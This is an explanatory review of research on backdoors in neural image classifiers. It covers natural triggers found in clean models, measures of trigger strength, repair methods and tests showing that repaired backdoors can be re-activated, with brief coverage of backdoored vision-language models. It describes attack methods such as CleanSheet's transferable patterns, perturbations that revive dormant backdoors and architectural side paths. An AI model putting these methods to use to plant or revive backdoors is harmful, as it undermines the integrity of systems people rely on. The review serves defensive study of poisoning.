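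A search program can't ask a person at every step, so they replaced the last condition with a size limit. For each type of planted trigger, they looked for a natural counterpart by minimising

L(f(g(x)), y_t) + λ · k · (D/β)^b

where D measures how much g changes the image, β is the limit, and λ, k and b are constants. With k = 1 and b = 10, for example, the size term without its weight λ is 0.001 when D is half the limit and 6.2 when D is 20% above it. The search can therefore change the image almost freely up to the limit. A result counted only if it was no larger than the planted trigger it imitated.

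The search found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In the most striking case, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9% of the image, made VGG16, an ImageNet classifier from the official PyTorch collection, assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. In a deliberately backdoored ImageNet model used for comparison, the planted patch covered 4.6% of the image. Neural Cleanse found only 24 of the 315, and the best existing scanner found 65, all of them patches.

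The next table shows the results for 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers. Tao and colleagues tried five or six random target classes per model and reported the highest ASR. They computed ASR over the whole test set, so chance is about 10%.

| Type of trigger the search imitated | Average ASR | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the image replaced | 99.95% | 99.9%, 100% |
| Patch | 88.3% | 75.9%, 95.5% |
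| Pattern blended over the image | 86.4% | 61.3%, 99.9% |
| Photo filter | 68.0% | 29.5%, 94.4% |
| Input-aware (a different pattern for each image) | 57.7% | 37.5%, 82.1% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 31.5% | 18.9%, 46.4% |

Some of these results are weaker than they look. If half of a car photograph becomes part of an aeroplane, a person might also be unsure what it shows, so the first row hardly meets the researchers' own fourth condition. Blended triggers could make up as much as 20% of the blended image, which can change a pixel by 51/255, more than six times the common perturbation budget of 8/255. The input-aware search trains a network to compute a new pattern for each image, which is close to an ordinary adversarial attack. The patch results are the most convincing, because a small fixed patch leaves the object recognisable.

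The warp trigger mostly failed. Tao and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on slight distortions of fine lines, which don't occur in real photographs. If they are right, planting a trigger can teach a model to respond to something that ordinary training would not teach it to detect.

### Why clean models share the same weaknesses

*Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) republishes the study with additional experiments, mainly on the causes of the backdoors. It covers 54 of the models and reports the same 315 backdoors, so it isn't independent confirmation.

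In one experiment, researchers trained three models on different random selections of 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They then searched each model for a trigger that made it classify images from one class as another, using the same two classes each time. All three triggers consisted mostly of blue pixels, and each worked on the other two models, with attack success rates between 80.9% and 96.3%. The weakness therefore reappeared when training was repeated, although any two of the training sets shared most of their images.

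Triggers also carried over between network designs. The researchers built triggers jointly on three of eight downloaded CIFAR-10 models, and most of these triggers had an ASR above 70% on the other five. Retraining one network with other settings, such as a different batch size or learning rate, lowered their ASR by around 20 points in some cases, but they still worked on about half the images or more. Tao and colleagues conclude that the dataset is the main cause, which fits Reese and colleagues' account of natural trojans.

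Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, tested the role of the data more directly. Their attack, CleanSheet, needs only some of the target model's training data, or similar data, and never queries or inspects the model itself. The attacker trains several substitute networks and optimises one mask and pattern against all of them. In each round, the attacker adjusts the pattern on one substitute after another, then averages the resulting versions. This is meant to keep what all the substitutes respond to and discard what only one does.

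On 64 normally trained models, the average attack success rate was 98.7% for CIFAR-10, 97.5% for CIFAR-100, 91.8% for German traffic signs and 95.0% for house numbers. Ge and colleagues report 70.3% for ImageNet, but they count an attack as successful if the target class is among the model's five highest scores. By the usual measure, the average over their 15 ImageNet models is about 43%. The attacker in that experiment had only about 10% of the training images.

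The attack also worked when the attacker and the target model shared no images. When the substitute models were trained on one half of CIFAR-10 and the target on the other, the attack success rate was 93.9%. On CIFAR-100 it was 75.8%, and other ways of dividing that dataset gave rates from 39% to 99%. A pattern that works on a model trained on different photographs must rely on something common to photographs of those classes, or to the way networks learn them, rather than on peculiarities of individual training images.

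Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, searched clean models without choosing a target class. Their method trains a generator to produce patterns for an image's own class, then reverses the sign of the pattern to push the image away from that class, and records which class the model assigns it to instead. To locate the trigger more precisely, the method compares the model's sensitivity at each position with that of a reference model trained on clean data.

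On clean models for handwritten digits, traffic signs and celebrity faces, the patterns consistently led to one class in each model: class 9 for digits (81.4% attack success rate), class 38 for signs (73.7%) and class 61 for faces (90.5%). After Sun and colleagues retrained the models on images with these patterns and correct labels, the success rate fell below 0.3%. They don't report the size of the patterns, so the figures don't show how easily someone could use them in an attack. But a planted backdoor would also be expected to make the search keep ending in one class, and these models had no backdoor.

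### The argument that triggers and features can't be told apart

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues at MIT argue that a trigger is simply another feature of the training data. In one example, they planted a natural-looking trigger by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, leaving the label "cat" unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model's prediction towards "cat". The altered training pictures are fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so it is unclear what a detector should flag.

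In the other example, nobody changes the training data. ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model choose that class. Earlier researchers found that deer antlers do the same on CIFAR-10. By most definitions of a backdoor attack, the ball and the antlers are triggers.

The argument starts from robust statistics, the study of how to draw conclusions from data that may be partly corrupted. Its methods work because the statistician knows something about the uncorrupted data. If uncorrupted measurements follow a bell curve, for example, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is suspect. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. A dataset in which many cats wear hats could come from an attacker or from a website where people dress up their cats, and nobody can tell which from the images alone.

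Every defence therefore adds an assumption, often without stating it. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four:

| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned images form a separate group in feature space | Attackers can design poisoned images to blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a simple form | A hat is neither |
| Poisoned images don't help the model classify clean ones | Clean-label poisoning can make them compatible with the clean data |
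| Ordinary training images share enough common features that rare ones aren't needed | Real datasets contain many useful features that are rare |

This is an argument from examples, unlike the cryptographic proofs that some backdoors are undetectable in a finished model. It also applies only to a defender who knows nothing beyond the dataset. A person who knows that wearing a hat doesn't make an animal a cat can reject the association. The tennis ball is a weaker example than the hat, because the altered picture does contain a tennis ball. A model that must give one label to a picture of a dog and a ball isn't clearly wrong to choose the ball.

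### Measuring the strength of a feature

Having argued that triggers and features are the same kind of thing, Khaddaj and colleagues compare them on one scale. They define a feature as a function φ that gives 1 if an image has some property and 0 if it doesn't. "Has cat ears" is a feature, and so is "has a red square in the corner". The support of a feature is the set of training examples that have it:

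Φ(S) = {(x, y) in S : φ(x) = 1}

For a backdoor, the support includes all the poisoned images.

The strength of a feature describes how much one more example of it changes the trained model. Let g(k) be the average output on an image with the feature, for models trained on exactly k examples that have it and not on the image itself. The output here is the margin, the score of the image's labelled class minus the highest other score. Poisoned images carry the attacker's label, so a positive margin on them means that the attack works. The strength is

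s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average margin on triggered images is 1.0 for models trained on 240 poisoned images and 1.6 for models trained on 260. Twenty more examples raised the margin by 0.6, so the trigger's strength is about 0.6 / 20 = 0.03 per example. If adding twenty pictures with grass raised the margin on such pictures from 4.00 to 4.02, the strength of grass would be 0.001. Grass is a weak predictor of any one class because it appears with many, while the trigger always comes with the same label.

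Estimating g(k) takes many models. The researchers put a small red square on 500 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images (1%) and changed their labels to class 0. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the poisoned dataset. Each half contained 250 poisoned images on average and almost always between 215 and 285. The models were ResNet-9s, small networks that train in about 40 seconds, and training them all took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. For each image and each k, the researchers averaged the margin over the models that had trained on k poisoned images but not on that image.

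The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with k, while the margin on clean images didn't change. Each additional poisoned image therefore strengthened the model's response to the trigger without visibly affecting anything else.

A trigger's strength can be near zero even when the attack usually succeeds. In a later experiment with 5% of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time, but among models trained on random halves of the data, the margin on triggered images did not rise with the number of poisoned examples. Each model already had about 1,250 of them, so one more made almost no difference. The strength became measurable again when the models were trained on random selections of 30% instead. Strength can therefore be compared between features only when neither has reached this plateau.

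### Does the trigger's effect recur from one training run to the next?

The 100,000 models were trained separately on different selections of images, and their average margin varied regularly with the number of poisoned images. This would not have happened if the response to the red square had been an accident of particular runs or had depended on a few special poisoned images. The trigger's effect is therefore a repeatable result of training this kind of network on this kind of dataset.

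Someone who knows which images will go into training can even estimate, before training, how strongly the average model will respond to the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues approximated a model's margin on a given image by adding up one weight for each image in the model's training set. Estimates of the trigger's strength from these weights closely matched the measured strength for poisoned images.

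The averages don't show how much individual runs differ. An average margin of 1 could mean that every model has a margin of about 1, or that half have 5 and half have −3, in which case the trigger fails in half of the models. Tajalli and colleagues' repeated runs suggest that the amount of variation depends on the attack, since three attacks gave almost the same ASR each time, while the warp's ASR varied widely. Two random halves of a dataset share about half of their images, so the runs were not fully independent.

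Nor did the experiment look inside the networks, so it shows that the response to the trigger recurs but not whether the mechanism does.

Natural backdoors also recur after retraining. The blue patterns worked on three models trained on different selections of CIFAR-10, much as the red square had a steady effect. Recurrence therefore can't show whether someone planted a weakness or the model learned it by itself.

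### Are planted triggers stronger?

To get around their own argument, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature among those with equally large support. They expect a trigger to be strong because a working backdoor must raise the margin on triggered images from low to high with few poisoned examples, while most natural features produce no such rise. For example, if the margin is −5 with no poisoned examples and 5 with 500, the average gain is 10 / 500 = 0.02 per example, so the strength must reach at least 0.02 at some point between 0 and 500 examples.

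They turned this into a defence that searches for the group of training images that most strengthen one another's labels, removes the highest-scoring 10% and retrains. They tested it on eight versions of CIFAR-10 with patch triggers, using both false and correct labels and different poisoning rates. The defence reduced the attack success rate from between 15.7% and 99.2% to between 0.8% and 3.6%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, partly because the method also discards thousands of clean images. The evidence for the underlying assumption was weak only in the 5% experiment in which the margin had stopped rising, and changing the size of the training selections corrected this.

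In these datasets, planted triggers were stronger than the natural features they competed with, but all the triggers were patches, and none was designed to be weak. The researchers reply that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to flag the weaker one first. But an attacker who planted a weak trigger knows about it and can use it, while the stronger natural feature may remain undiscovered.

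Tests on trained models also suggest a difference. STRIP detects triggered images by overlaying other pictures on an incoming image and checking whether the prediction stays the same, because a planted trigger tends to dominate whatever else is in the image. Tao and colleagues tested it on natural patterns that make a model assign images of every class to one target class, using a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images. On 16 of 20 ImageNet models, STRIP missed at least 20% of the triggered images. The researchers attribute this to natural patterns consisting of features the model normally uses, which get lost among the features of the overlaid pictures. On CIFAR-10, STRIP missed CleanSheet's patterns 98.3% of the time.

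A trigger the model learned by itself can be at least as strong as a planted one. The VGG16 patch was one-fifth the size of the planted patch and worked on nearly all images. In the TrojAI programme, small patches on traffic signs never worked that well on clean models. The models' adversarial training probably doesn't fully explain this, because Tao and colleagues searched five adversarially trained ImageNet models and found small patches with an ASR above 70% on four of them. The fifth, trained against the largest perturbations, needed a pattern above the size limit, and its clean accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 75.8% for a normally trained model.

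### Does it matter who put the weakness there?

An attacker can choose a planted trigger, but someone who exploits a natural backdoor is limited to the patterns a search finds. Tao and colleagues reported results for the best of several target classes, and the patterns that Sun and colleagues found led to a class the model was biased towards. A thief who wants a face recogniser to mistake people for one particular employee may find no natural pattern that causes this error.

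If a sticker makes a car's software misread a stop sign, that error is equally dangerous whether somebody planted the response or the model learned it in ordinary training. Tao and colleagues compare both to software vulnerabilities, which are dangerous whether a programmer added them on purpose or by mistake.

A trigger's origin does matter for deciding whom to blame and what to do next. A planted trigger means somebody had access to the data or the training process and may have planted others. Removing the poisoned images and retraining eliminates a planted trigger, as it did in the eight CIFAR-10 experiments. A natural backdoor would probably return after retraining on the same clean data, because the blue patterns carried over well between training runs.

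A few methods try to infer from the model whether a trigger was planted. *EX-RAY* (2021) compares the features that a recovered trigger activates with those that distinguish its source class from its target class. The trigger is probably natural if the features are the same and probably planted if they differ. The method was a response to scanners that judge triggers by size, which can mistake natural triggers for planted ones. In one round of TrojAI, the planted triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, and a scanner that allowed patterns of 3,200 pixels could wrongly flag more than 400 of 552 clean models. Comparing features works against triggers that have nothing to do with either class, such as coloured polygons, but a hat added to images of cats or an optimised pattern that resembles the target class would be much harder to classify.

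### Regularities in the data and perturbations fitted to one model

Some patterns mislead a clean model because they reflect something in the data, as antlers do for deer. A search can also find a pattern that happens to push images across one network's class boundary but has no such effect on another network. To tell the two apart, researchers can test the pattern on a model that somebody else trained, preferably on different images and with a different architecture.

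Tao and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and searched both it and a ResNet-50 for patterns that make the models classify dogs as cats. The transformer's pattern looked like features of a cat. Its attack success rate was 80.4% on the transformer and 72.4% on the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's pattern looked like random pixels and rarely worked on the transformer. Dogs and cats are easy to confuse, so a less similar pair might have given a weaker result.

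The limit on the size of a change also affects what kind of pattern a search finds. Ge and colleagues made universal perturbations by two standard methods and tried them on CIFAR-10 models they had not used in the search. The average attack success rates were 30% and 38%, compared with 98.3% for CleanSheet. They argue that a small limit leaves no room for recognisable features, so the search fits the details of the substitute network it uses. CleanSheet's patterns are larger and show parts of the target class. In a test, 20 volunteers noticed the full-strength pattern in nearly all images but still named the original object correctly 94.2% of the time.

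Even patterns that reflect the data are partly fitted to the models used to find them. Without the two techniques that make CleanSheet's pattern work across networks, its attack success rate on four CIFAR-10 models was only 25% to 53%. The full version reached 5.6% to 33.8% on CIFAR-100 models trained to resist adversarial examples, because those models rely on different features from the normally trained substitute models. But universal perturbations partly transfer between networks, so they are not specific to one model.

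Planted and natural triggers overlap too. In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker changes some of the training labels but none of the photographs. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes a method in which a program chooses a feature already present in the photographs as the trigger. On a version of CIFAR-10, it chose image borders, because many of the images had one. The pattern was natural and only its link to the target class was planted, so a search of the finished model would find a border that works as a trigger, much as it would if most of the bordered images had happened to come from one class.

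## Does the backdoor survive further training and repair?

Researchers usually test whether a backdoor has survived further training or deliberate repair by showing the model the planted trigger again and measuring the attack success rate (ASR), which is how often the model gives the target class. Most published repairs bring the ASR close to zero on small datasets, but a network can stop giving the target class while keeping much of its response to the trigger.

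### What each kind of repair changes

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on clean images. It can change every weight, but the loss is no longer computed on triggered images, so it doesn't penalise the backdoor. A unit that responds only to the trigger outputs zero on clean images, so training on them doesn't directly change the weights into or out of it. Those weights change only through side effects, such as the gradual shrinking of all weights that many training recipes include, or large changes elsewhere in the network.

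Pruning changes only the neurons it deletes, so it leaves most of a trigger detector intact when the detector is spread over hundreds of neurons. Distillation trains the model to imitate a teacher network only on clean images, so, like fine-tuning, it never trains the model on images that contain the trigger.

Unlearning targets the backdoor directly by training the model on triggered images with correct labels. Defenders seldom have the real trigger, so most unlearning methods use a pattern from trigger inversion or, in adversarial unlearning, perturbations that mislead the model when added to clean images.

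### When fine-tuning is enough

When Liu and colleagues introduced fine-pruning in 2018, they argued that fine-tuning alone would not remove a backdoor. Sha, He and colleagues disagreed in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) and tested the claim in three situations.

In the easiest situation for removing a backdoor, a user takes a backdoored image encoder, adds a new classifier head and trains for a new task. In one experiment, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.8% when the user trained only the head, but fell to 12.7% after one pass through the data when the user trained the whole network. In the second situation, the user adapts a backdoored CIFAR-100 classifier to CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning for 100 passes cut the ASR of a BadNets patch from 94.5% to 22.1%. In the hardest situation, the user fine-tunes a backdoored classifier on a clean version of its own training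 set. The blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 still had an ASR of 97.8% after 100 passes.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered most. At a rate of 0.0001 the ASR stayed high for 100 passes, at 0.001 it declined gradually, and at 0.1 it collapsed within one pass, but clean accuracy also fell. Sha and colleagues therefore designed "super-fine-tuning", in which the rate repeatedly rises and falls, peaking at 0.1 at first and at much lower values later. This cut the ASR of the blended backdoor to about 8% and kept clean accuracy at 93.7%.

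These results assume a defender with plenty of clean data. The main tests used the whole training set, though 20% of it was usually enough. With 10%, or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the blended backdoor kept an ASR of 95.4%. Raising the peak rate to 0.3 fixed this in almost all cases, but it lowered the blended model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. Other repair studies usually allow the defender 5% of the training set or less.

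Ordinary fine-tuning has been less effective at removing backdoors in more recent tests on larger models. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, studied models that describe images or answer questions about them. The attacks made the models output a fixed phrase when an image carried the trigger. After fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples, five of six attacks on one captioning model still had an ASR above 83%. On a question-answering model, fine-tuning cut the ASR of the blended trigger from 97.5% to 0.2%, but the model's score on clean questions fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

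### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, argue that repaired models still contain their backdoors in a dormant form. They applied six repair methods to classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor, giving the defender 5% of the training data. To measure what was left, they defined a backdoor existence coefficient, which compares the repaired model D with the backdoored model A it came from and with a clean model C:

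1. In each layer of A, find the channels that respond most to the trigger, using the trigger-activated change. Record the activations of these channels on triggered images, and do the same for the channels in the same positions in D and C.
2. Measure how similar the recorded activations of two models are, using centred kernel alignment. This method checks whether images that one network represents alike are also alike in the other. It gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Call the similarity between D and A S_DA, and the similarity between C and A S_CA.
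3. Rescale the result so that the backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model scores 0, and average over the N layers:

ρ = (1/N) Σ (S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

S_AA is the backdoored model's similarity to itself, which is always 1. If one layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.40 in the clean model and 0.85 in the repaired model, that layer contributes (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75.

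Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed high after repair, even when the ASR was near zero. Among the six methods, it was notably high for FST, which resets the network's final layer and then fine-tunes. FST reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98.3% to 2.4%. Resetting the final layer cuts the link between the trigger's features and the target class but does little to the earlier layers that detect the trigger, so one would expect a high coefficient.

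However, a repaired model starts as a copy of the backdoored one. Its 37th channel probably still has much the same function as the original's, whereas the 37th channel of a separately trained clean network could have any function. The repaired model should therefore score well above zero even if it no longer responds to the trigger at all. The coefficient's level is hard to interpret because its only reference points are the backdoored and clean models. To separate the effect of copying from a surviving backdoor, one could compute the same coefficient for channels that don't respond to the trigger, or for a model that has unlearned the real trigger.

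Comparing repairs with each other is more informative, because all the repaired models started from the same backdoored model. The coefficient was lowest for three methods (I-BAU, SAU and FT-SAM), and in most cases it correlated strongly with how easily a perturbation could restore the attack. But Zhu and colleagues suggest that these three methods score low because they resemble adversarial training. Adversarial training makes even a network that never had a backdoor harder to perturb, so it could produce the correlation by itself.

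### A small change to the old trigger

Zhu and colleagues also searched for a single small change that, added on top of the planted trigger, would make it work again. They limited this universal perturbation to 5% of the brightness range (about 13/255), optimised it on 1,000 triggered images, and measured the attack success rate on the test set.

With access to the weights, the search raised the average ASR on repaired CIFAR-10 models from 17.0% to 93.9%. The starting average is high because Neural Cleanse had failed to repair four of the seven models. Excluding the models it treated, the average rose from 8.9% to 93.2%. The main exception was the input-aware backdoor. After repair by I-BAU, an adversarial unlearning method, the search raised its ASR to only 21.8%. With access only to the models' output scores, the search reached an average ASR of 59.9% over all six methods.

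Clean models are vulnerable to universal perturbations too, so the important comparison is the same search on a clean model, which the researchers also ran:

| Network and dataset | Clean model, weights known | Repaired models, weights known | Clean model, scores only | Repaired models, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |
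| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, most of the restored ASR does not depend on the backdoor, since the perturbation reaches 85% on a model that never had one. The repaired models' small advantage in the scores-only test comes from the Neural Cleanse models. Without them, the repaired models average 57.6%, practically the same as the clean model's 57.0%. These results add to the doubt about the alternative triggers that Abad, Franch and colleagues found on repaired CIFAR-10 models.

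The Tiny-ImageNet results are better evidence of a surviving backdoor, because the search worked nearly twice as often on repaired models as on the clean one, and nearly three times as often when it did not use the weights. No clean model went through the same repair, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the repair.

### How quickly repaired models relapse

Another way to look for a dormant backdoor is to poison the repaired model again and see how fast it learns the trigger. Sha and colleagues ran this test, although their main argument is that fine-tuning works as a repair. With 1% of the images poisoned, a clean model needed 15 passes through the data to reach an ASR of 81.9% with a BadNets patch, while repaired models exceeded that level within three to six passes. With 0.1% poisoned, three passes raised the ASR to 76.3% in a model defended by an earlier method, but to only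 2.3% in one repaired by super-fine-tuning.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used far fewer poisoned images. They retrained repaired CIFAR-10 models for five passes on 1,000 images. Depending on the attack, these included five images with the BadNets patch, one with the blended trigger, ten with the SSBA trigger or two with a clean-label trigger. The table shows the ASR for ResNet-18 models originally attacked at a 5% poisoning rate.

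| Model | Highest ASR before retraining | BadNets, after | Blended, after | SSBA, after | Clean-label, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, never backdoored | 0.9% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Unlearned with the real trigger | 3.4% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Wu and Wang's pruning | 4.2% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU (adversarial unlearning) | 5.8% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
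| FT-SAM (fine-tuning with perturbed weights) | 4.8% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST (final layer reset) | 0.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI (unlearning a recovered trigger) | 2.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

The clean model is a good control for how fast any network learns the trigger. Min and colleagues deliberately used few poisoned images, since ten images with the BadNets patch would already have raised the clean model's ASR considerably. The test therefore measures a head start, because a clean model can learn the same backdoor but needs more examples.

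The model in the second row also descends from the backdoored one, but it hardly relapsed. So descent from a backdoored model is not enough to cause a relapse, and the other repaired models must have kept something that unlearning the real trigger removed or overrode.

It is hard to tell whether unlearning removed the trigger detector. Unlearning trained the model for 20 passes on data in which 10% of the images carried the trigger with correct labels. Even if the detector is still there, a handful of contrary examples may be too few to reverse the effect of that training.

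Relapse also depends on the network. In ResNet-50 models repaired by I-BAU, the same retraining restored the ASR to 98.5% for the blended trigger, but only to 17.9% for BadNets and 23.7% for the clean-label attack. The clean ResNet-50 reached at most 4.4%.

An attacker usually cannot retrain a model that somebody else has repaired. Min and colleagues therefore trained a generator that changes each triggered image by up to 16/255, so that the repaired model responds as it would if retraining had restored its backdoor. This raised the attack success rate by an average of 66 percentage points across five repair methods.

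The first version of their search found changes that also fooled clean models, as an ordinary adversarial attack would. They then added a penalty for changes that misled the model that had unlearned the real trigger, and the resulting changes had little effect on clean models. The researchers took this as proof that the changes are not ordinary adversarial perturbations, though the penalty itself produced some of that selectivity. Still, if the changes mislead other descendants of the backdoored model but not this one, they must exploit a difference between this model and the others.

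### Repairs designed to prevent relapse

To explain why unlearning the real trigger lasts, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of a backdoored model W₀ and a repaired model W₁:

W_t = (1 − t) W₀ + t W₁

The mixture is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the repaired model at t = 1. After ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. After a repair that unlearned the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until that share exceeded 80%. The researchers conclude that ordinary repairs leave the model too close to the backdoored weights, so a little retraining restores the backdoor.

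Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), aims to move further away. It first recovers an approximate trigger by inversion and puts it on images with correct labels. Ordinary unlearning would then calculate each training step at the model's current weights W. PAM calculates it at

W + ρ (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

which is a point at distance ρ from W in the direction of the backdoored model. The backdoor is stronger there, so the training step has to correct more. PAM applies that step to W itself.

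On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with 5% poisoning, the average ASR after PAM was 2.2%, and retraining on the few poisoned images raised it only to 4.6%. Unlearning with the real trigger gave an average ASR of 1.3%, which rose to 2.2% after the same retraining. PAM was less successful on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ASR after retraining averaged 7.5% and reached 14.3% for SSBA. Clean accuracy there fell from 73.1% before repair to 68.2% after.

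Min and colleagues also set ρ to 0.9 for some attacks on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for others, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose ρ this way. They report that results vary little once ρ exceeds 0.3 and suggest choosing the largest value that keeps clean accuracy acceptable.

Yang and colleagues subtract the backdoor instead of training it away. Their method resembles removing a backdoor direction from a vision transformer's weights, but the defender doesn't need the trigger. It assumes the attacker started from a public pretrained model, so the defender can calculate the update ΔW by subtracting the public weights from the suspect ones. The defender then trains the public model for a few steps on 64 clean examples and compares the main directions of that update with those of ΔW.

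Most directions of the backdoored update were within 30 degrees of a direction in the clean one. A few were more than 70 degrees from all of them. With these outlying directions as the columns of a matrix D, the repair is

W_new = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

The attack success rate fell to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. In a smaller test on a CLIP model that classified ImageNet photographs, the method cut the rate from 95.3% to 0% without a loss of accuracy.

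As a control, the researchers removed the same number of directions, chosen at random from the ten strongest. The average ASR for the BadNets patch was still 70.7%, so it matters which directions the defender removes. But when they kept only the outlying directions of the update, the ASR was also low. The backdoor evidently depends on the directions that serve the ordinary task as well.

Removing the outlying directions also slowed the backdoor's return. Yang and colleagues retrained repaired captioning models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired by two pruning methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50, while the ASR of the model without the outlying directions rose much more slowly. The researchers infer that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. To establish this, they would need to show that the repaired model relearns it no faster than a clean one,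 but the comparison included no clean model. It also covered only one captioning model and two attacks, both with patch triggers.

The method needs the weights from before the attack as a reference. It therefore can't repair a network that learned its backdoor while training from random weights, as most of the CIFAR-10 classifiers in backdoor research did.

### Repair in the TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues describe how the TrojAI programme scored repairs, with a measure called fidelity:

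fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

For example, a repair that cuts the ASR from 100% to 20% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90% scores 0.80 × 0.947 = 0.76. For clean models, the first factor is set to 1, so a repair that damages them lowers the score. Fidelity covers only the planted trigger, so a repair that made the backdoor dormant without removing it would get the full score.

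One team reported results on classifiers of traffic signs whose backdoors responded to patches:

| Method | ASR after | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The two better methods leave the backdoor in the classifier's weights and add a second network. For each incoming image, this network compares the classifier's activations with those for 300 clean reference images, then either rejects the image or replaces the activations with corrected ones. A copy of the classifier without the second network still has a working backdoor.

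The second network also had to be trained on 288 other classifiers, half of them with known backdoors. In a related test, the attack success rate after correction rose from 18% to 29% when the reference images came from a different source.

Other teams did change the weights. One method, SEAM, trains the model on clean images with random labels, so that it forgets both its ordinary task and the backdoor, and then restores the ordinary task with a small set of correctly labelled images. Reese and colleagues still list complete removal among the programme's unsolved problems. They conclude that the methods reduce the threat, but "defenders cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

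Abad, Krček and colleagues independently tested 16 published defences against five attacks, running more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The results varied substantially with the dataset, the network and the attack, and several defences did much worse on harder datasets than their designers had reported. Nearly 60% of the published defences they reviewed work on a model that has already been trained, when the defender knows least about how the backdoor got there.

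Overall clean accuracy can also stay high when a model stops recognizing a whole class, as happened with one vision transformer after its backdoor direction was removed. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) therefore tests six repair methods for drops in accuracy on individual classes.

### Backdoors in the architecture

All these repairs act on the weights. The most drastic repair is to discard the weights and train again from scratch on clean data, which removes a backdoor the network learned from poisoned images but not one the attacker built into its architecture.

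An attacker could, for example, add a side path that measures how strongly a checkerboard pattern appears in the image and adds the result to the score of one class. If the path contains no adjustable weights, training cannot change it. Ordinary photographs rarely contain the pattern, so the path has almost no effect on clean images and training is unlikely to compensate for it. Every model with this architecture has the backdoor, whatever its starting weights and training data.

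A backdoor built into a network's architecture is more stable than a learned one, but also easier to find. Reese and colleagues left architectural backdoors out of the TrojAI tests because most models use well-known published architectures. A buyer can compare the network's definition with the published one and ask the seller to justify any difference.
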